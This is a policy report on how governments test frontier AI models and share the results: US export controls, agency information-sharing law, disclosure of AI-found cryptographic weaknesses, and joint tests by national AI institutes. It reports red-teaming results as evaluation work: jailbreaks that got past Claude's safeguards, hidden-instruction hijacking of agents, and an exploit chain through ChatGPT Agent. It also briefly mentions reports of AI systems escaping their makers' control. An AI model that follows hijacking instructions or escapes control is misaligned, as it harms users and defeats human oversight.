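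Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. The same firm reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request.

The order also affected parties that Washington presumably did not want to harm. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access to Mythos, while some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept theirs. As written, the letter would also have required a licence for British government testers.

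### Should the tester hold the power?

The best evidence for keeping testers and enforcers apart comes from aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited American pilots to report dangerous incidents. Many pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports and removing the names. NASA has since received well over a million reports.

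AI testers need similar candour. An agency can use a legal demand to obtain the model and its documents, but an engineer who suspects a weakness can still keep quiet about where to look. The Fable case could make this worse. After Amazon's researchers found a flaw that many models shared, one company's product became unavailable worldwide. That gives the next researcher who finds such a flaw, especially one employed by the developer, a reason to say less about it.

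The other argument for separation is scientific credibility. If an uncertain result could lead to a fine in the billions, the developer's lawyers would attack every assumption, and testers might report only what they could defend in court. But lawyers sometimes find real errors. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was the kind of challenge Commerce should have heard before it acted.

Supporters of giving one agency both powers can point to the AI Office's experience in the summer of 2026. The office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were inadequate, and it could insist on more. An institute that relied on voluntary agreements could only have asked again. Anthropic also offered the American government more after the suspension than before, although it had just lost its main product for 18 days and may have been acting more out of obedience than candour.

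Aviation also shows what a body can't do without the power to make rules. American accident investigators don't have that power. After a crash in 1989, they recommended that small children travel in their own restraints instead of on an adult's lap, but in 2005 the FAA declined to require it. The FAA reasonably argued that some families would avoid the extra fare by driving, which is more dangerous than flying. An enforcer has to weigh consequences outside the investigator's job, and an AI regulator might similarly have to weigh the loss of a model that thousands of companies use to defend their networks.

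Suppose, for illustration, that a tester without enforcement powers finds 90% of serious problems because developers confide in it, and that developers fix 60% of the problems it reports. Then 54% of all serious problems get fixed. Developers would tell an enforcer less, so it might find only 65% of the problems, but if it got 95% of those fixed, the total would be about 62%. If developers voluntarily fixed 95% of what the tester without powers reported, its total would rise to about 86%. The choice therefore depends largely on how many developers would ignore a warning.

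The American case is weak evidence for either side. CAISI and BIS were already separate offices in one department, and the arrangement produced neither a published finding nor a clear procedure. It seems to have lacked a rule connecting the test to the decision, such as a duty for the enforcer to disclose the evidence to the developer and consider its response. European law comes closer, since outside experts can run the evaluation while the Commission decides what to do about it. Nobody yet knows how well that works in practice, because the Commission's AI Office does not appear to have evaluated a model this way.

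### Proposals in the United States

The newest American arrangement gives no agency any of the four powers. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and to do "tremendous self-policing". Two months later, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. A violation of the pact might go unnoticed unless the company reported it.

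Several members of Congress want compulsory tests. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The penalty is for avoiding the programme, so a developer could apparently take part, get an alarming result and still release the model. The department would later send Congress a plan for permanent rules.

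The threat of a fine would deal with developers that never volunteer for testing, but for risks other than nuclear ones, the Energy Department would have to borrow much of its expertise from other agencies, as under Biden's plan. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that outlines security testing of frontier models.

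Anthropic said on the day of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

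Sacks has a point about cost, because a company as large as Anthropic can pay for permanent evaluators and months of paperwork more easily than a new competitor can. Its staff would also know the rules well if they had helped to write them. But his objection is stronger against rules for all developers than against a power over only the most advanced training runs, which would mainly affect Anthropic and a few rivals. Congress could also write the thresholds itself instead of adopting the companies'.

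Blocking training would let the government act before a model could do harm inside the company building it. A ban on release would not prevent that harm. But the testers would have no finished model to test. They would have to judge from earlier models, versions saved during training and the developer's forecasts, so they would depend on the company to be candid even more than they do now.

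## What agencies may tell one another

Even if a company tells one agency everything, the other agencies benefit only if that agency is allowed to share what it learns. Information about advanced models moves in four directions, each with its own legal instruments and limits.

| From and to | Usual instruments | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to agency | Voluntary agreement, or a legal demand in the EU | The developer's conditions |
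| Agency to agency | Memorandum of understanding, secondment, presidential order | Security clearances, trade-secret law, promises to the developer |
| Government to government | Memorandum between institutes, intelligence agreement | Consent of the country or company that supplied the information |
| Government to industry and the public | Private briefing, clearinghouse, public advisory | Classification, and the risk of helping attackers |

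### What companies show CAISI

CAISI has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and agreed to provide access to their major new models and to collaborate on research into measuring and reducing risks. By the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, the Trump administration had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit its directives, according to UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). Those directives came from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

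NIST has described the new agreements only in outline. They cover tests before and after release, including in classified environments, and let evaluators from other agencies take part. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, because a refusal does not show what a model can do. These versions are more dangerous than the ones on sale, so companies have good reason to ask who will handle them.

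The agreements do not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether CAISI may inspect a model's weights or only query it, how long CAISI may keep a copy, or whether the company must disclose what its own tests found. They also cannot tell which agencies may receive the results, or what changed when the administration renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI terms.

For the 30-day reviews, the White House order of June 2026 calls for "appropriate" protections against leaks, theft and disloyal insiders, along with limits on use and disclosure. Such limits might let officials test a model's hacking ability but bar them from using the model against a foreign network or describing the test results to CAISI. The actual terms are presumably in the framework that the White House has kept private.

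Technology could reduce how much each side has to reveal. Edwards reports that in March CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to test models while keeping data confidential. In one common approach, the developer loads its model and the agency loads its questions onto a protected computer, which releases only the score, so neither gets access to the other's material. This suits automated question sets better than red-teaming, in which an expert has to read the model's replies to decide what to try next.

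### From one agency to another

American agencies often arrange to share information through a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what each intends to do. These memoranda are rarely enforceable in court and cannot override a statute. Agencies can learn more through a secondment, in which one lends an employee to another, because the employee can explain how a test worked and notice what a written report leaves out. But an NSA tester who spent a year at CAISI would still have to keep the NSA's secrets from colleagues without clearances.

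The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, and offenders also lose their jobs. Agencies may share trade secrets with one another when another law or a regulation authorises it, but a cautious official will want to see the authorisation first. Some fields have stricter rules. The Food and Drug Administration generally may not reveal a manufacturer's trade secrets outside the health department, except to the courts and Congress. If a company told the agency exactly how it had retrained a language model to diagnose patients, the agency would probably need the company's consent to tell CAISI.

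The recipient of secret results needs both a clearance and an official reason to know them. The agency that produced the results can also mark a document so that nobody may pass it on without the agency's permission.

These limits can defeat a duty to share information. Suppose Biden's 30-day reporting rule were still in force, and the NSA found that a model could break into a common brand of router through a flaw known only to the agency. Suppose also that the CAISI analyst responsible for the model had no clearance. Because the rule made an exception for classified information, the NSA could comply by reporting only that the hacking risk was high. The analyst would not learn whether the danger came from that one flaw, which the manufacturer could repair, or from a general hacking skill, which only the model's developer could address.

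Now suppose the analyst has a clearance, but the developer's agreement names only the NSA as a recipient of confidential information. The NSA would then need the developer's consent to share the details. A presidential order to share them anyway would put the agency in a difficult position, because the developer could respond to the broken agreement by refusing to submit its next model.

Both problems are easier to solve before the test. An agreement can name every agency that may receive results, and can treat the model itself, which few people need to handle, differently from a one-page finding. Intelligence agencies have long written for readers with lower clearances by putting a less secret version of a report below a "tearline", so that they can detach it and send it on. In the router example, the NSA could tell CAISI what type of device was at risk and whether a repair would remove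 the danger, without describing the flaw.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act imposes confidentiality rules on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act, including outside experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code, may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article also preserves the authorities' right to exchange information and issue warnings, so a developer could not easily use a contract to stop the AI Office from alerting a national authority.

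The AI Office can pass on much of what a developer tells it, but the EU's AI Act gives it no right to a national intelligence agency's secrets. If French intelligence officers knew that a model could exploit an unpublished flaw, they could decide for themselves whether to tell the Office.

### Between governments

On 1 April 2024, the American commerce secretary and the British technology secretary signed a memorandum of understanding between their AI institutes. The institutes were to share information about the abilities and risks of advanced models, carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model, and consider exchanging staff. The memorandum is a statement of intent and did not change either country's secrecy laws.

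It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. Both signatories have left office and both institutes have new names, but neither government seems to have announced that it has ended. A wider technology deal in September 2025 also provided for the institutes to work together, though the US government reportedly suspended work on that deal three months later. The institutes were nevertheless still cooperating in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of a Chinese model.

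A memorandum between institutes does not replace a company's consent. If a developer lends CAISI an unreleased model under an agreement that covers only American officials, CAISI cannot send the results to UK AISI without the developer's consent. UK AISI partly avoids this problem by making its own arrangements with developers.

Agencies can share secret information under older agreements. American and British signals intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets under a formal agreement since 1946, and the NCSC is part of the British agency, GCHQ. A separate treaty from 1958 covers nuclear weapons. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also belong to the intelligence arrangement, while France, Japan and South Korea depend on other agreements. A secret test result could therefore reach the NCSC but not the AI institute in Tokyo, even if Britain and Japan had equally good reasons to want it.

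Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. UK AISI states that it is not a regulator, and CAISI is not one either, so it is doubtful whether the two foreign bodies most interested in the Commission's tests could receive confidential information about them under this article.

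### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

The June order told the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to coordinate searches for software flaws, check whether reported flaws were real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches. AI models may have found these flaws, but the flaws are in other software, and the clearinghouse has no stated role in sharing assessments of the models themselves.

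AI makes this coordination more necessary because it lets many people find the same flaw at once. If 20 companies scan a free software library and each finds the same 50 flaws, the volunteers who maintain it could receive 1,000 reports. Someone who recognised the duplicates could reduce them to 50.

The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that it brings together the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the defence department with infrastructure operators and open-source software organisations. It mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. Anthropic was expected to take part. The administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data,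 or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

CISA has since taken on at least part of the work. In August, it and the Treasury launched a reporting tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps check whether flaws are real (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but some help with deciding what to patch first seemed realistic. There seems to be no public count of the flaws Gold Eagle has passed on or helped to fix, so its results are hard to judge.

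After the June order, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy asked how the clearinghouse would be governed, who would take part and what responsibilities they would have. The answers could affect whether companies report anything. An electricity company might worry that a report would reveal its weaknesses, or that customers could sue if it acted too slowly on a warning. The NSA's part in the clearinghouse is another concern because the agency uses unpublished flaws to break into foreign systems. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it secret, but does not seem to have explained how that process applies to Gold Eagle.

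CAISI has no named role in the clearinghouse. In 2025 the AI Action Plan recommended a similar centre for sharing information about AI threats, with CAISI among the bodies leading it. Because CAISI tests models, it could have warned other agencies which kinds of flaw the next models were likely to find.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Gold Eagle's procedures work for a mistake in one program, which the program's maker can patch. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is much harder to deal with, because every organisation that uses the method has to replace it.

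On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing the abilities of unreleased models, had separately found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had "promptly reported" the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

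The statement does not name the agency they told. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling both the NSA and CAISI since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. It is not public which agency heard first, and the companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. Both agencies had a use for the information because the NSA protects classified networks and employs many of the government's codebreakers, while CAISI's parent, NIST, writes the civilian encryption standards.

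The public learned of the findings in a confusing order. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on Monday 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which was unrelated to the secret findings and which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday the NSA disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting encryption now in use, and urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

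Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed and that the matter was urgent, but that he could not give all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key encryption, needed replacing (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms in current use, and posed no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA". Two days later the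 companies identified themselves. The classified channels let Britain confirm the discovery to its own public within a day of the American announcement. It is unclear whether UK AISI also heard through its agreement with CAISI.

The two governments drew different conclusions. The NCSC used the American advisory to stress its existing timetable, which, as Martin notes, gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their moves forward to the first half of 2027. The NSA aimed its advice mainly at classified and military networks, which explains part of the difference. A British hospital could still reasonably wonder whether 2030 was soon enough, and the NCSC could not show it the evidence.

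The government and the companies withheld the names of the algorithms and the methods. They also did not reveal how serious the weaknesses were, which left room for alarm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. VandeHei gives a less dramatic account, in which the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

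### What the NSA reportedly asked for

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA responded that it was not slowing AI, as Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. In their joint statement, the companies do not mention a pause and argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

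If the NSA did make the request, it had no obvious legal power to enforce it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord, which dates from 29 September, as a set of voluntary commitments. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, invoked it on 5 December when he called on the companies to act responsibly. Geller reported in October that Clayton also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms. After the suspension of Fable 5 in June, a company might well hesitate to refuse an informal request. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but does not name the models.

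One reason to keep the team small is that each added person raises the chance of a leak. If each person who knows the method has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 2% with 20 people and 39% with 500. These figures don't include theft by hackers, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

Secrecy becomes less useful as others get closer to the same discovery, and two companies had already made this one separately. If a hostile government has a 10% chance each month of finding the weakness without help, the chance that it has done so is about 47% after six months, 72% after a year and 99% by the end of 2030. Keeping the method secret could therefore protect an organisation that replaces its encryption by mid-2027, but would do little for one that waits for the British deadline. It also cannot protect messages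 that adversaries have already copied to decrypt later, and the NSA says such copying is happening.

These figures support hiding the method while telling people which systems to replace first. Naming the affected algorithms would also have shown attackers where to look, but Prince had already pointed publicly to the two most widely used families. An official list could have given a small bank the same guidance, and the bank would not have had to guess how much Prince knew.

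## Tests that agencies and countries run together

Two agencies that are allowed to exchange test results still have to make those results comparable. Official announcements use "joint testing" for several ways of doing this. In a joint test in the strict sense, the agencies agree on one design, use the same questions and scoring rules, and pool their findings. In parallel testing, each agency runs its own tests on the same model, and they compare conclusions afterwards. In joint research, the agencies study the testing methods themselves by changing one thing at a time, such as the software around a model, and measuring how much the score changes.

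A joint test can separate differences between models from differences between testers. If Japan's institute and Singapore's put the same Japanese questions to the same model and get clearly different scores, the cause must be how they ran or marked the test. Parallel tests are better at exposing a poor set of questions, because a model that does well on one agency's hacking tasks and badly on another's has probably not mastered the skill that both meant to measure. Joint research can show how large a gap between two scores must be to be meaningful. A single agency could do some of this alone, but it would rarely employ native speakers of ten languages, and it might never question its own methods.

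### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In November 2024 CAISI and UK AISI published the results of their first tests of the same model before its release. The model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* called this a joint evaluation with "separate but complementary tests". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the testing as parallel, which is more accurate. However, the institutes helped each other improve their methods and interpret the findings, and they gave Anthropic their initial results before the release. A month later they published similar work on OpenAI's o1.

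The technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then known, covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 tests did not cover safeguards. In the table, the figure in brackets is the score of the best other model in the same test.

| Subject | Tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: 40 public puzzles | CAISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
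| Hacking: apprentice-level tasks | UK AISI | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving AI models, where 100% is the best human result | CAISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

In both hacking tests, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. CAISI took its puzzles from Cybench, a public benchmark. UK AISI used 47 tasks at several levels of difficulty, including 32 that its own and outside experts wrote privately. Each institute gave a model ten attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt worked. This is a reasonable rule for hacking, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.

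The o1 results show why a second tester is useful. CAISI found that o1 solved 18 of the 40 puzzles, against 14 for the best other model, while UK AISI found that o1 did worse than Claude on apprentice-level tasks. Someone who had seen only CAISI's result would have thought o1 was clearly better at hacking. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved every puzzle that any other model solved, plus three that none of the others could, all in cryptography. Its advance was real but narrow, and UK AISI's tasks mostly did not detect it.

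The British figures are also less precise than they look. In November, UK AISI gave Claude a score of 36% on 14 apprentice-level tasks. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave the same Claude model 46% on 13 such tasks. Five successes out of 14 make 36% and six out of 13 make 46%, so one more success and one fewer task raised the score by ten points, a change at least as large as the gap between Claude and o1 in December.

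CAISI published its biology results, but UK AISI withheld its own for both models, so the public can't compare the two agencies' findings in the subject where a second opinion might have been most valuable. CAISI gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, gene cloning and scientific figures, and roughly matched them at reading tables. With software tools, it slightly beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

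Both institutes got past Claude's safeguards, using different attacks. CAISI found that variants of public jailbreaks got Claude to comply with most harmful requests. UK AISI reused, unchanged, an attack it had written against the previous version of the model. The new version complied with 78% of requests in one public set on the first attempt, and with 98% within five attempts. Together, the results are much harder to dismiss than either alone, because a fault in one institute's attacks or marking would not explain the other's success.

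Specialist agencies also helped test o1. Hacking experts from the NSA and CISA read records of what the models had done and judged how realistic the puzzles were, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped CAISI with biology. CAISI had just set up TRAINS for this kind of cooperation.

The institutes acknowledged that they may have underestimated what a determined user could achieve, because they had the models for a short time and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They tuned their agent software mainly for Claude, which may have put the other models in the November comparison at a disadvantage. The early copy of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so both institutes had to adapt their software. In both reports, the institutes warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model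 is safe or fit for release.

The scores are now out of date. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and later models have done much better.

### What the two institutes did next

In January 2025 CAISI described joint research on hijacking agents with hidden instructions. American staff and British red-teamers wrote new attacks against agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, while the strongest attack in an existing benchmark had worked 11% of the time against the same agents, so a tester who used only the old attacks would have underestimated how easily the agents could be hijacked.

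Much of the institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic that year concerned safeguards. Both companies published accounts of it in September, though they had little reason to publicise any warnings they ignored. CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with a hijacking attack, CAISI could take control of the computers the agent was using in a session, succeeding about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The institutes also attacked Anthropic's filters, and one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching them.

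The clearest joint test of a 2026 model is the two institutes' July assessment of Kimi K3. Both the US government and UK AISI also attacked the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model, before its release, but it is unclear whether they worked together.

### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, which has an institute and hosted a summit on AI in February 2026, is not among them.

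After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. In a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government presented this as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The new name leaves out the word "safety", which had already been dropped from the names of the British and American institutes.

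After CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, NIST wrote that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement. These aims can coincide because American developers benefit if ten governments accept the same test. But the United States does not appear among the participants in either of the network's two larger exercises.

The network now mainly produces guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July meeting in Seoul, held alongside a machine learning conference just after members had completed their first best-practice document. They discussed testing tools and the difficulty of evaluating agents. Individual members also write about open questions. Singapore's institute, for example, discussed how to test a complete product and not just the model inside it, and France's INESIA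 advised testers with little money to start by asking which decision their results could change. Agents are the next subject for shared guidance.

### The exercises

The network has published the results of three exercises, the last of which had two separate parts.

| Exercise | Lead | Models | Languages | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, autumn 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore ran it | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one benchmark | Three public benchmarks |
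| Safeguards in several languages | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language |
| Agents: leaks and fraud, 2025 | Singapore | Two, unnamed | 9 | 156 tasks per language |
| Agents: hacking, 2025 | United Kingdom | Two open-weight models, unnamed | Not compared | 119 tasks |

The pilot tested models on school arithmetic, reading comprehension and general knowledge. NIST acknowledged that the first two tests were probably too easy to show differences between good models. That did not matter much, because the three institutes wanted to learn how to run a test together. Their technical staff met every week to coordinate.

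In the next exercise, the institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute ran the tests, while the other members checked translations and judged the answers in the languages their staff spoke. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also credits Japan and Britain with leading roles.

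One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, by up to 10 or 15 percentage points. They were weakest for protection against trickery, at around 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. Privacy results were unexpectedly worse in English than in other languages. In more than 80% of cases where a model gave an acceptable answer in one language but not in another, the human judges attributed the difference to what the model had written rather than to their own inconsistency.

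Translation caused problems that a single national institute would probably have missed. One prompt tested respect for copyright using T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would have been impolite. A program that looks for phrases like "I cannot help with that" could easily miss these indirect refusals.

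In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the institutes tested agents instead of chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on leaks and fraud, in which agents had simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third group tested whether the agent was careful, for instance by asking it to post a list of messages, one of which contained a password.

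The better model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the other about 23%. These results are worse than any in the chatbot exercise, but not every failure involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons.

A single pass rate can mislead, because a model may pass a safety test only by failing to complete a harmful task. On the tasks about sensitive information, the weaker model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's team read the records and found that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi and that its tools broke more often, so it failed to do harm that it had started to do. The team expects such agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

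UK AISI led the part on hacking. The EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025) and Australia also ran tests, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. CAISI did not take part, although the institutes used its version of Cybench. They ran two models on the 40 Cybench tasks and on 79 easier ones from another benchmark, Intercode, ten times each, and then varied the settings.

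The choice of benchmark affected the scores more than any setting did. Both models succeeded in more than half of their attempts on Intercode and in only about a tenth on Cybench. Doubling the amount of text a model could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Removing one of the agents' tools also made little difference, because the agents found workarounds, such as running the missing program from inside another one.

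The institutes also found faults in the test. The instructions for one Intercode task named the file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required the agent to download a file that the test computer could not reach. A search of the records found signs of such problems in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Stronger models might have worked around them, but a tester who looked only at the final score would have blamed the model for some of the test's errors.

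### Why the same answers got different marks

The best lesson in measurement was that the institutes' automatic grader, a language model that marks the answers of other models, agreed with people more in some languages than in others. In the exercise on ten languages, Vij and colleagues compared the grader's verdicts with those of people and found that they differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 8.3% in French.

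In one case, a user claimed to have a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model raised legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The grader accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning. The human judge rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage testing the man without his knowledge. In the most common kind of disagreement, as in this case, a model gave a warning but then helped anyway, and the grader took only the warning into account.

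Suppose people accept 70 of 100 Japanese answers. The grader would differ from them on about 19, wrongly accepting 15 and wrongly rejecting four, so the model would score 81% instead of 70%. That 11-point difference is about as large as the average gap between the two models in the exercise, and two institutes could differ by that much on the same model if one used people and the other used the grader.

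The institutes changed their procedure for the exercise on agents. They used two automated graders instead of one, recorded more than a pass or a fail, and kept the graders' verdicts off the main sheet where people entered their own, to avoid influencing them. The changes made disagreements between the graders and people easier to see but did not eliminate them. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter than the human judges.

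The network's July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), turns some of this experience into common rules. It recommends that testers always use the same scoring criteria and graders for the models they compare, and check an automatic grader against human judgments on a representative sample. It allows more flexibility in the settings used to produce the answers. A tester who wants to measure a model's best performance may adjust the prompt to suit that model, but has to record each change and its effect.

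The hacking tests show why using one fixed setting for every model would be a mistake. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while the other's hardly changed. The second model had other settings that limited its randomness, which probably kept its score stable. CAISI and UK AISI had mostly used a temperature of 1 in their 2024 tests, whereas the network's baseline was 0.7, so differences in scores between the two projects could have come from the settings rather than the models' skill.

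The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most of what is specific to testing agents, studies of how much a model helps a person, and how to interpret results. Governments therefore agree more on the cheapest tests than on those from which they would learn the most about serious harm.

### What joint tests have changed

No joint test appears to have stopped or delayed a release. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude knowing that both institutes could get past its safeguards. Its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing as part of the company's work with outside experts. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, saw "significant shortcomings" in the results. The institutes, however, pointed out that other public models had the same weakness.

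The repairs of 2025 show that safeguards have changed, but it is harder to tell how much the institutes' cooperation contributed. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI would presumably have fixed them just as quickly if Britain had no institute. Cooperation may have helped in less visible ways, for instance by letting each institute learn from the other's attacks.

The network's exercises have changed methods, as the members intended. They said openly that the scores were not their main interest. Vij and colleagues named the two models but not which of them got which score, and the later exercise did not name its models at all. This probably made it easier for ten governments to cooperate, some of which are home to the developers. But a hospital in Nairobi can't use the results to find out which model is safer in Kiswahili, only that the choice matters, because the two models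 differed by up to 31 percentage points in that language.

### Does sharing a test spoil it?

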